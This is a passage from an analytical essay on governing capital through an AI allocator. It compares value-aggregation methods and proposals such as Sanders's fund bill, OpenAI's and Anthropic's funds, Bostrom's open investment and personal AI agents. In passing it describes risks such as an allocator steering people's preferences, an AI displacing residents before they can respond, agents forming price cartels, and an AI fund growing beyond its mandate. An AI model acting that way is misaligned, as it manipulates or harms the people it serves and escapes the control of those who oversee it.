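Their argument from inefficiency is weaker. They revive the socialist calculation debate and add results from computer science showing that finding the best plan under uncertainty can take an impractical amount of computation. But markets don't find the best plan either, so an allocator would only need to find a better plan than markets do. Whether it could depends more on what it could learn about people and projects than on its computing power.

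They also think an impartial AI of this kind is politically infeasible. Any company able to build one needs investors and must obey its own government, so the likelier result is a "tyranny of creator values". A public project backed by many countries could prove this prediction about developers wrong. Guthmann's plan to put the state in charge would remove the investors but leave the government, which has interests of its own.

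They propose instead to have many AI systems, each following norms suited to its role. People would negotiate these norms, as drivers with different ideas about life accept the same speed limit. Applied to capital, this might mean separate funds for separate communities, with shared rules about what they may do to one another.

When people can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using norms they would have agreed to, or letting each group run its own system if it does little harm to others. The second option doesn't fit the dam, which would do others a lot of harm. Under the first, whether the province could flood the valley would depend on whether the rule required the residents' consent, so both sides would fight over the rule as hard as over the dam. An AI that worked out which rule they would have agreed to would in effect be deciding the case. Still, the approach has a real advantage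 for the many investments that don't resemble the dam, because people can agree on rules for those without agreeing on what everything is worth.

### Thick models of value

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) propose giving AI systems a better description of what people care about than preferences or written principles provide. They object that preferences mix values with addictions, fads and social pressure, and that written principles such as "be helpful" leave too much to interpretation. Their "thick models of value" would record why something matters to people and how it relates to their other values.

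Such models would limit what can count as a value without specifying which values are right. They could exclude things, such as wealth, that people want only as a means to something else. They could also require that a value or norm come from real situations and practices, serve a recognisable function in human life, or improve on an earlier value or norm.

The most developed example is a "moral graph". A language model interviews people about a difficult question, such as how a chatbot should advise a Christian girl considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to when deciding. Someone who starts with a Bible verse may end up talking about access to a trusted mentor. Participants then judge whether a person becomes wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation. The graph combines these judgements to identify the values people consider wisest. In a representative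 sample of Americans, 89 percent thought the process and result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

That is an impressive level of agreement on a divisive subject, but the participants had little to lose. Someone whose value isn't chosen can ignore the chatbot's advice, whereas a community overruled on a dam loses its valley. The study also doesn't show what an allocator should do if people find neither value wiser.

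Edelman and colleagues also suggest that AI intermediaries could bargain for large groups of customers and pay suppliers according to how much they helped those customers flourish. An allocator could judge investments the same way. But suppliers would then have a reason to raise measured flourishing without improving people's lives, and the researchers list resistance to manipulation among the problems they haven't solved.

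They also consider an AI that gets permits for an infrastructure project and displaces many people before they can respond. They propose that AI representatives with models of the residents' values negotiate just as fast and give reasons that people can check later. For a dam that takes years to build, it is simpler to wait and ask the residents. The researchers themselves describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical".

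### Giving people money

An allocator might invest wherever returns are highest and give everyone the proceeds in cash to use as they like, so that it doesn't have to judge their values. Bob could spend his share on fishing trips and Alice hers on concerts. This works well for food, clothes and holidays, and the allocator needs to know very little about anyone.

Distributing cash is less neutral between people's values when they want things they can only have together. Suppose a school that teaches in a minority language costs 100 a year, and 20 families will each pay up to 6. They can raise 120, which is enough to keep the school open. The allocator then builds a railway, and five families leave for better jobs in the city. The remaining 15 can raise only 90, and the school closes. The 15 families have as much money as before and still want the school, but they can no longer fund it.

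The valley is a harder case, because money cannot bring it back. The allocator could offer its residents compensation, but some would refuse to name a price, and the allocator would be wrong to treat their refusal as a demand for more. The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued that different goods should be distributed by different rules, and that turning success in one sphere into power over another is unjust. If he is right, paying people for a sacred place may add to the wrong of destroying it.

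Maximising returns is also a choice about values. An allocator that funded only the most profitable housing might fill a province with cheap city flats and make small farms unaffordable. People could spend their dividends as they liked, but the allocator's investments would have helped set the prices they paid.

### A parliament of moral views

In 2009 the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that someone unsure which moral theory is right could decide how to act by imagining a parliament. Each theory would have delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be true, and the delegates would bargain over what to do. An allocator could use a similar parliament for a population, with seats in proportion to the number of people who hold each view.

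Suppose 60 percent of delegates favour growth and 40 percent favour heritage. They must decide whether to dam a valley and whether to drain a marsh for an airport. Growth delegates value the dam at 3 and the airport at 5. Heritage delegates value saving the valley at 9 and saving the marsh at 2. Under majority rule, the growth delegates win both votes and the heritage delegates get nothing.

If each side's chance of winning a vote equals its share of the seats, both have a reason to bargain. Without a deal, the growth side expects 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 and the heritage side expects 0.4 × 11 = 4.4. If they agree to save the valley and build the airport, the growth side gets 5 and the heritage side gets 9. Both do better, and nobody has to compare one side's utilities with the other's.

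The result depends on how the seats are divided. If the growth side had 70 percent of them, it would expect 5.6 without a deal and would refuse this one, although it might accept a lottery that gave the valley some chance. The people who consider the valley sacred may be 1 percent of the population. Somebody has to decide whether they get 1 percent of the seats or more, and whether future generations get any.

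Bargaining also needs delegates who can say what they would give up. Carla's delegate couldn't say whether an airport was a fair trade for the valley. A delegate who thought that no benefit could justify flooding the valley would trade away everything else to save it, and might still lose it.

### A ranking with gaps

The allocator could instead accept that its ranking has gaps. It would reject every plan that was clearly worse than another and tell people when it could not rank the plans that remained. Chang favours this approach in Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026). She says that ranking options that are on a par already distorts their value, and proposes that AI should learn to recognise hard choices and hand them to people. People could then resolve each choice by committing themselves to one option.

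Gaps can lead to avoidable losses. Suppose a dam could be built in either of two equally sacred valleys, and that the northern dam would generate 200 megawatts and the southern one 210 at the same cost. Someone with Carla's views would find both building and not building acceptable in each valley. But an allocator that builds only in the north preserves one valley and gets 200 megawatts, when it could have preserved one valley and got 210. Herlitz calls such losses "value leakage". Even if the options in each pair differ by only $10, a thousand pairs can waste $10,000.

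Herlitz treats this as a problem of coordination between decision-makers. A single allocator therefore has an advantage, because it can compare both plans before it starts. But if it learns about the southern site only after building in the north, it must flood the second valley too to avoid the inferior combination, so its arbitrary first decision would determine the later one.

People would also have to settle the hard decisions. If an allocator made a million investment decisions a year and 1 percent were hard, that would leave 10,000 for people to settle, or about 27 a day. They would probably delegate most of these to officials or to other AI systems. Herlitz warns that prejudice can more easily influence the choice when the official criteria leave several options open.

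A population has no single will, so it can't commit to building a dam the way a person can commit to a career. The legal scholar Richard Pildes and the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argue that people must first take part in democratic institutions to form a rational ranking of collective choices, according to an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Incommensurable Values* (2007). If they are right, an allocator that did all the earlier work itself and asked people only the final question might find that they had no considered answer.

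### When investment changes what people want

All three replies start from the values that people have now, but large investments change those values. Suppose the province is evenly split over the dam. If the allocator builds it, factories and newcomers arrive for the cheap power, and forty years later 80 percent of residents are glad of it. If it keeps the valley, pilgrims and guides settle there, and forty years later 80 percent are glad of that. An allocator that predicted both futures perfectly would still not know which one to choose, because in each one most residents would approve of the choice.

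The allocator might also learn to favor people whose preferences cost less to satisfy. Suppose it costs 10 to give someone the life they want in the valley and 2 to satisfy someone who wants a city flat and good entertainment. A budget of 100 can then satisfy 10 people of the first kind or 50 of the second. An allocator told to satisfy as many people as possible would have a reason to fund schools, towns and media that led more people to want city life. This differs from manipulating a welfare survey, because people would be satisfied and would answer the survey truthfully.

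A mandate that counted only the wishes people had when the allocator took office would preserve their mistakes. Societies that once accepted slavery came to reject it, and nobody should want an agent that invested according to the older view. Edelman and colleagues therefore look for changes in values that the people who change see as improvements, for example because a new value corrects an error or omission in an old one.

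That test works well for slavery, but it doesn't settle the case of the valley. Grandchildren who grow up beside the reservoir may never have held their grandparents' belief, in which case they can't have corrected it. They may prefer cheap power because they are used to it, and grandchildren who grew up with the valley may prefer the valley for the same reason.

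## Narrower ways to delegate

Most of the difficulties described so far grow with how much the agent controls and for how long. A population could decide separately which capital to hand over, which decisions about it to delegate, for how long, and who may take it back. For example, a parliament could let an AI pick the shares for a tenth of the country's pension savings for five years, while parliament cast the shareholder votes and an ordinary law divided the income. Another country might let an AI calculate benefit payments under rules set by law but not let it buy anything.

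The capital that people hold back also makes the rest easier to manage. If half of a country's steel mills stay in private hands, steel still has a market price, and the agent can use that price to judge whether a bridge is worth building. Parliament can also compare the agent's results with those of private investors, as Norway compares its oil fund's results with a benchmark index.

### From philanthropy to kill switches

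Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, sort schemes for sharing the wealth of an automated economy by how much control citizens get over the capital itself. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, which in their essay includes full robotics.) From least control to most, the schemes are:

| Scheme | What people receive | Their hold over the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners | None |
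| Universal basic income | Cash from the state | They elect the politicians who tax and regulate firms |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends or public services | The state also votes as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital | Assets of their own | They vote and collect dividends themselves, wherever the firm moves |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Machines and buildings of their own | They can redirect, shut down or destroy them |

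The case for control starts from the worry, which Kulveit and colleagues also raise, that governments may neglect citizens whose work they no longer need. A basic income would then last only as long as the state chose to pay it and firms obeyed the state.

Trammell and Ho think this view may be too fatalistic, because rich countries already support many people whose labour has little market value. Rich taxpayers also fund the courts that punish any of them who cheat. But a similar argument would imply that the public could safely depend on philanthropy. Robot owners might cooperate only with owners who gave money to the public, so each would have a reason to give. Nobody recommends relying on this, since a quarrel or a new bargain among the owners could end the giving.

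Kill switches would restore something like the right to strike. Suppose 1,000 citizens each own one machine, and the government stops honouring the ownership rights of 300 citizens. Those 300 can switch off their machines and cut output by 30 percent, which gives everyone else a reason to settle. Trammell and Ho grant that the proposal may sound cartoonish and that badly designed switches on critical infrastructure would be immensely dangerous. They include it mainly to illustrate how far control could go.

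The danger is greatest where machines depend on one another. If a power plant has 100 essential parts with 100 different owners, and each owner has a 1 percent chance of switching off on any day, the plant runs on only about 37 percent of days. A single owner could also threaten to shut down the plant unless the city met their demands. Switches would therefore suit bakeries and small farms better than power grids.

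An allocator could fall at very different points in this ordering. Guthmann's superintelligence would hold all the capital under a constitution that required equal distribution, but nobody could enforce that constitution against it. People might have a large income but less control than under a basic income, where they can vote out the politicians who tax the firms, so the plan belongs next to philanthropy in the ordering. If a parliament appointed the allocator for five years and had the actual power to dismiss it, the arrangement would be closer to a sovereign wealth fund with an unusually free manager.

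Trammell and Ho acknowledge that the ordering is only approximate. Citizens may have more say over firms through a democratic fund that votes its large holdings aggressively than they would as millions of small shareholders who never coordinate.

Even if control is worth having, the state need not provide it. People could use a basic income to buy bonds, voting shares or a family farm, or spend it all and trust that next month's payment will arrive. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why the state might provide capital anyway. People may save too little because they are used to being able to live by working. Concentrated ownership may endanger everyone, so a person who keeps some capital also protects others. And a large fund may invest and vote more cheaply than millions of small owners.

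These reasons support different schemes. Good AI advisers would weaken the first. The second favours universal basic capital with limits on sales, because when people sell their capital, some of the harm from the resulting concentration falls on others. The third favours a sovereign wealth fund and is also the essay's best argument for a single allocator.

### OpenAI's Public Wealth Fund

Some of the companies that expect to create this wealth have proposed ways to share it. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) reports that OpenAI published its ideas on 6 April 2026. The largest is a national Public Wealth Fund for every citizen, "including those not invested in financial markets", as quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. AI companies would help provide the initial money, and the fund would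 buy long-term assets in both AI companies and other businesses.

Because the fund would spread its money widely, citizens would not depend on OpenAI or its rivals staying ahead. But how much control they got would depend on who appointed the managers and cast the shareholder votes, which the proposal leaves to later negotiation.

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes its ideas as early and exploratory. By 9 June, OpenAI had received more than 400 responses and was considering whom to fund, with research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for using its models.

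### Senator Sanders's half share

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants the public to have votes in AI companies as well as income from them. On 18 June 2026 he introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would use a one-time tax to move half the stock of the largest American AI companies into a federal fund. The bill covers AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Fortune (2026). Large companies that also have other businesses would have to separate them from the AI business, so that the public got its share of the AI business.

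Seven commissioners would manage Sen. Bernie Sanders's proposed AI sovereign wealth fund and vote its shares. The president would nominate them from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. They would have orders to block company decisions that hurt the public, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The companies would still choose which data centres to build and which models to train, unless the commissioners stopped them.

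The office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. A 5 percent payout would be $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million people. But fast-growing companies often reinvest their profits and pay no dividends. If the fund had to sell 5 percent of its shares each year to raise the money, its stake would fall from 50 percent to about 18 percent after twenty years. The payments might still grow if the shares rose fast enough, but the public would have lost most of its votes.

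Sanders's office also says that the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if the companies lost value. That is true in the sense that the government would have paid nothing for the stock. But if share prices halved, a payment set at 5 percent of the fund would halve too, which would hurt people who had come to depend on it.

The plan's greatest strength is coordination. A company that slows down alone may lose to its rivals, but commissioners with half the votes in every large American AI company could press them all to slow down together. This power also worries critics, as the Washington Examiner's headline *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* shows. A president whose party controlled the Senate could fill vacancies with the friendliest names on the list and so gain influence over a whole industry.

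About seven in ten Americans asked in a June survey said the government should require such a transfer, according to Fortune (2026). But respondents didn't have to give anything up to say yes, and a bill would need to pass both houses of Congress and usually get the president's signature.

### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

On 18 October 2026, Anthropic voluntarily committed a much smaller portion, 5 percent of its shares, to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The fund might make large donations to charities or pay money directly to particular groups, such as workers affected by AI, according to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). If the company were worth $1.5 trillion, 5 percent would be $75 billion. Paying out 4 percent of that each year would provide $3 billion, about $9 for each American or $3,000 for each of a million displaced workers.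 The fund could help a chosen group, but it couldn't replace many people's wages.

The board may add another 2 percent of the shares for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline. If the company triples in value, the board could add either 8 percent or 4 percent, depending on whether each 50 percent step is calculated from the original baseline (four steps) or from the previous step (two steps).

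The fund would be a wholly owned subsidiary, so the public would receive gifts but have no ownership. Trammell and Ho put this kind of philanthropy at the bottom of their ordering. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026) reports that the fund's recipients and governance were still undecided on 26 October. ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) reports that Anthropic puts the total share dedicated to the public good at roughly 20 percent, counting the founders' pledge to give away 80 percent of their wealth and a scheme that matches employees' donations. For a future of unprecedented unemployment, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* goes further and mentions basic income, sovereign wealth models and ways of sharing equity, though the company says it is less certain about the right answers there.

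Anthropic's structure shows that control can depend very little on ownership. After the company went public in November, a single share held by its seven co-founders carried 50.1 percent of the general shareholder vote and no claim on profits, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Amazon owns 14.6 percent of the stock and Google owns 13.4 percent, but their shares carry no vote on general matters. The general vote elects three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose their own successors, elects the other four.

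If a public fund held half of Anthropic's ordinary voting shares and nothing else changed, it would have about 25 percent of the general vote and couldn't elect a director without the founders' support. A law like Sanders's would have to rewrite the charters of such companies as well as take their stock.

### Bostrom's open global investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes building on ordinary share ownership. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people, funds and governments all over the world would buy their shares. The limit on any one country's holding might be high, such as 20 percent. The host government would still regulate safety and could stop a dangerous product, but it would promise not to nationalise the company or impose punitive taxes on it. The company could spread its data centres across several countries so that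 no government could easily seize them all.

Property law is old and familiar, and Bostrom thinks it may hold up better under pressure than an institution invented for AGI. Rival powers that own part of the company would also have less reason to race against it or attack it.

Voting power need not match the share of profits here either. In one illustration, the share classes carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If investors held a million one-vote shares and the founders held a thousand 1,000-vote shares, the founders would have half the votes and a claim on about 0.1 percent of the profits. Bostrom wants both votes and profits to be widely spread, but the structure doesn't guarantee it.

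The obvious objection is that poor people can't buy shares. Bostrom responds by comparing the plan with an American national project. Americans are about 4.2 percent of the world's population, so even if they shared the benefits equally and nobody else got anything, the global Gini coefficient would be about 0.96. Bostrom's rough estimate for global share ownership is 0.90 to 0.92. Taxes on the profits would spread the benefits further, and charities or governments could buy shares for the poor.

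The comparison is fair to foreigners but reveals little about how people without savings would live, since most of the world would own almost nothing under either plan. It also relies on AGI shares spreading as widely as shares in general. Bostrom's strongest point is that his plan needs the smallest change, because companies already develop AI and sell shares abroad. Anthropic's flotation was a step towards this plan.

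| Plan | Who owns | Who votes | Who invests | Who receives the income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's fund | The public, through a national fund | Left open | The fund's managers | Every citizen |
| Sanders's bill | The federal fund, with half the stock | Seven commissioners, for that half | The companies | Everyone in America |
| Anthropic's fund | A subsidiary of Anthropic | Undecided in October | Anthropic | Charities or chosen groups |
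| Bostrom's model | Anyone who buys shares | Shareholders, by class | The companies | Shareholders, and governments through taxes |

In all four plans, people or companies make the investment decisions, although they might use AI. An AI managing OpenAI's proposed fund under an elected board would probably be the closest of these to a limited allocator.

### Scoring welfare and agency separately

A scheme can give people a good income and almost no power. In *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas (2026) therefore evaluate eleven policies separately on "welfare and resilience" and on "agency and democratic empowerment". They also consider how feasible each policy is and whether it would hold up across different economic scenarios. They wrote the July essay for the DeepMind Institute, a platform started by Google researchers that presents its essays as conversation starters and not as Google's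 official view.

Separate ratings help because a single total can hide what people are giving up. Suppose one scheme scores 9 for welfare and 2 for agency, while another scores 6 for each. With equal weights, the second wins 12 to 11. If welfare counts twice as much, the first wins 20 to 18. The ranking depends on the weights, and the people who would lose power have the best claim to choose them.

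A Google DeepMind paper also titled *Economic Policy for AGI* used an automated method with multiple agents to assess 24 policies for conditions ranging from mild disruption to an economy without labour. It recommends introducing policies in phases, with a negative income tax as the anchor. Such a tax pays people whose income falls below a threshold. With a threshold of $30,000 and a rate of 50 percent, someone with no income receives $15,000, and someone who earns $10,000 receives another $10,000. If nobody has any income of their own, everyone gets $15,000, so the policy becomes a basic income without a new law. In Trammell and Ho's terms, though, it gives people no more control over capital than a basic income does.

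### An AI agent for each person

A more radical alternative to the allocator would give each person an endowment and an AI agent to trade it for them. The agents would bargain with each other, and nobody would combine people's wishes into one objective. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe such a design in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025). They take the idea from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined shipwrecked people dividing an island's resources by auction. Everyone gets the same number of clamshells to bid with, and the auction continues until nobody prefers someone else's bundle. In the paper's version, each person's agent gets the same amount of a virtual currency.

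Suppose Alice and Bob have 100 tokens each, and their agents bid for 10 hours of computing and 10 hectares of land. Alice values an hour at 3 and a hectare at 1, while Bob values an hour at 1 and a hectare at 3. If the auctioneer sets both prices at 10 tokens, Alice's agent buys all the computing and Bob's buys all the land. Each gets a value of 30, whereas an even split would have given them 20 each. Neither prefers the other's bundle, since each could have bought it instead. Multiplying all of Bob's values by ten would not change what either agent buys, so the auction does not need the common scale that adding up utilities requires.

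The result is only as fair as the initial split of tokens. If Alice begins with 180 tokens and Bob with 20, the prices settle at 15 for an hour and 5 for a hectare. Alice then gets all the computing and 6 hectares, together worth 36 to her, and Bob gets 4 hectares, worth 12 to him. Equal holdings would soon become unequal if people could sell their tokens for ordinary money, much as people could sell their shares of space in *AI 2040*. Tomašev and colleagues therefore consider how easily value can pass between an economy of agents and the human one. A barrier between the two could also keep a crash among the agents from spreading, but it would limit what people could do with their gains.

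Equal tokens also don't guarantee equal bargaining. Someone with a better agent may get more for the same money, so a fair scheme might have to provide everyone with agents of similar quality.

Economists typically expect such markets to work well because, if everyone can trade everything they care about at known prices and nobody has the power to set those prices, no rearrangement can make one person better off without making another worse off. This can still hold when people value autonomy. If Alice's agent would earn her an extra 10 but she values making her own decisions at 12, she can decide for herself and nothing is wasted.

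The reasoning fails when one person's delegation affects other people's autonomy. Suppose 100 people would each gain 5 by letting an agent decide, but each delegation leaves everyone else with slightly less say over the economy, a loss that each of them values at 0.1. Everyone delegates, because the loss falls on other people. Each person then loses 9.9 from the other 99 delegations and ends up 4.9 worse off than if nobody had delegated. A common rule could help, such as requiring the market to clear once a day so that people can keep up without an agent.

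Even a large number of personal agents may provide few independent opinions. Suppose a million agents run on three models, with shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, and copies of one model all make the same mistakes. They would provide only about 2.6 independent opinions (1 divided by the sum of the squared shares). An error in the most popular model would send half the agents into the same bad investment, and they might all try to sell on the same day. Owners could restore some variety by giving their agents different instructions. A regulator could also limit how many agents ran on one model, but some people would then have to use a model they liked less. Agents formed price cartels on Vending-Bench, so personal agents might also collude against the people who trade with them.

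### What a single agent would still add

The best argument for full delegation over these narrower schemes is that some investments are profitable only if others are made too. Suppose a port and a railway cost 100 each. If both are built, each returns 150, but either one alone returns only 50. Separate investors will build only if each thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to build. An allocator would build both and gain 100. But the two investors could also sign a contract to build both, and AI agents would make such contracts cheaper to negotiate. Where there are too many parties for contracts to work, a government could give one agent control of only the linked projects.

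AI may increase the advantage of central coordination. Firms usually stop growing when managing another activity costs more than buying its output in the market. Imas, introducing a joint project on the economics of AI, expects that this limit could disappear if AI agents coordinate well enough. An allocator could then manage far more than any company does today. But an economy of personal agents might also end up with a few enormous firms. Even with markets, its citizens would then face something close to a single planner.

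Scale also affects returns. If one pool of savings earned 8 percent a year and small accounts earned 6, the pool would be worth about 75 percent more after thirty years. But savers might get most of that gain without a single pool. If five large funds each earned 7.8 percent, their savers would end up with only about 5 percent less than in the single pool. These returns are hypothetical, but a fund with a fifth of a country's capital is probably large enough to buy into almost anything.

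With several funds, people who dislike how one invests can move their money to another. This is a problem when a fund also redistributes wealth, because rich people will leave first. A country can avoid this by making contributions compulsory and letting people choose only the manager. Sweden does this for part of its state pension. Workers can choose from many funds, and the money of those who don't choose goes into a state-run default fund. Most new workers never choose, so the option to leave probably puts only mild pressure on the default fund, but it does let a minority with strong objections move their money.

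Separate funds can also serve purposes that a single objective would have to trade off against each other. In Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* (2026), Peter Dorman argues for putting AI under many purpose trusts, each bound to its own public purpose, instead of a single public owner. One trust could protect valleys while another built dams, though a court would still have to settle disputes over the same river. Having several trusts also makes mistakes easier to correct. If one trust tries a bad idea, comparing its results with the others' reveals the mistake, and only part of the country's capital has gone into it.

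A limited agent may not stay limited. Suppose an AI fund starts with 10 percent of a country's capital and earns 20 percent a year while everyone else earns 10. If both reinvest everything, the fund will own half the capital in about 25 years, without anyone voting to give it more. To keep the fund at a tenth, the population must cap its share and pay out the excess to people, which will get harder as more of them come to depend on the fund's returns.
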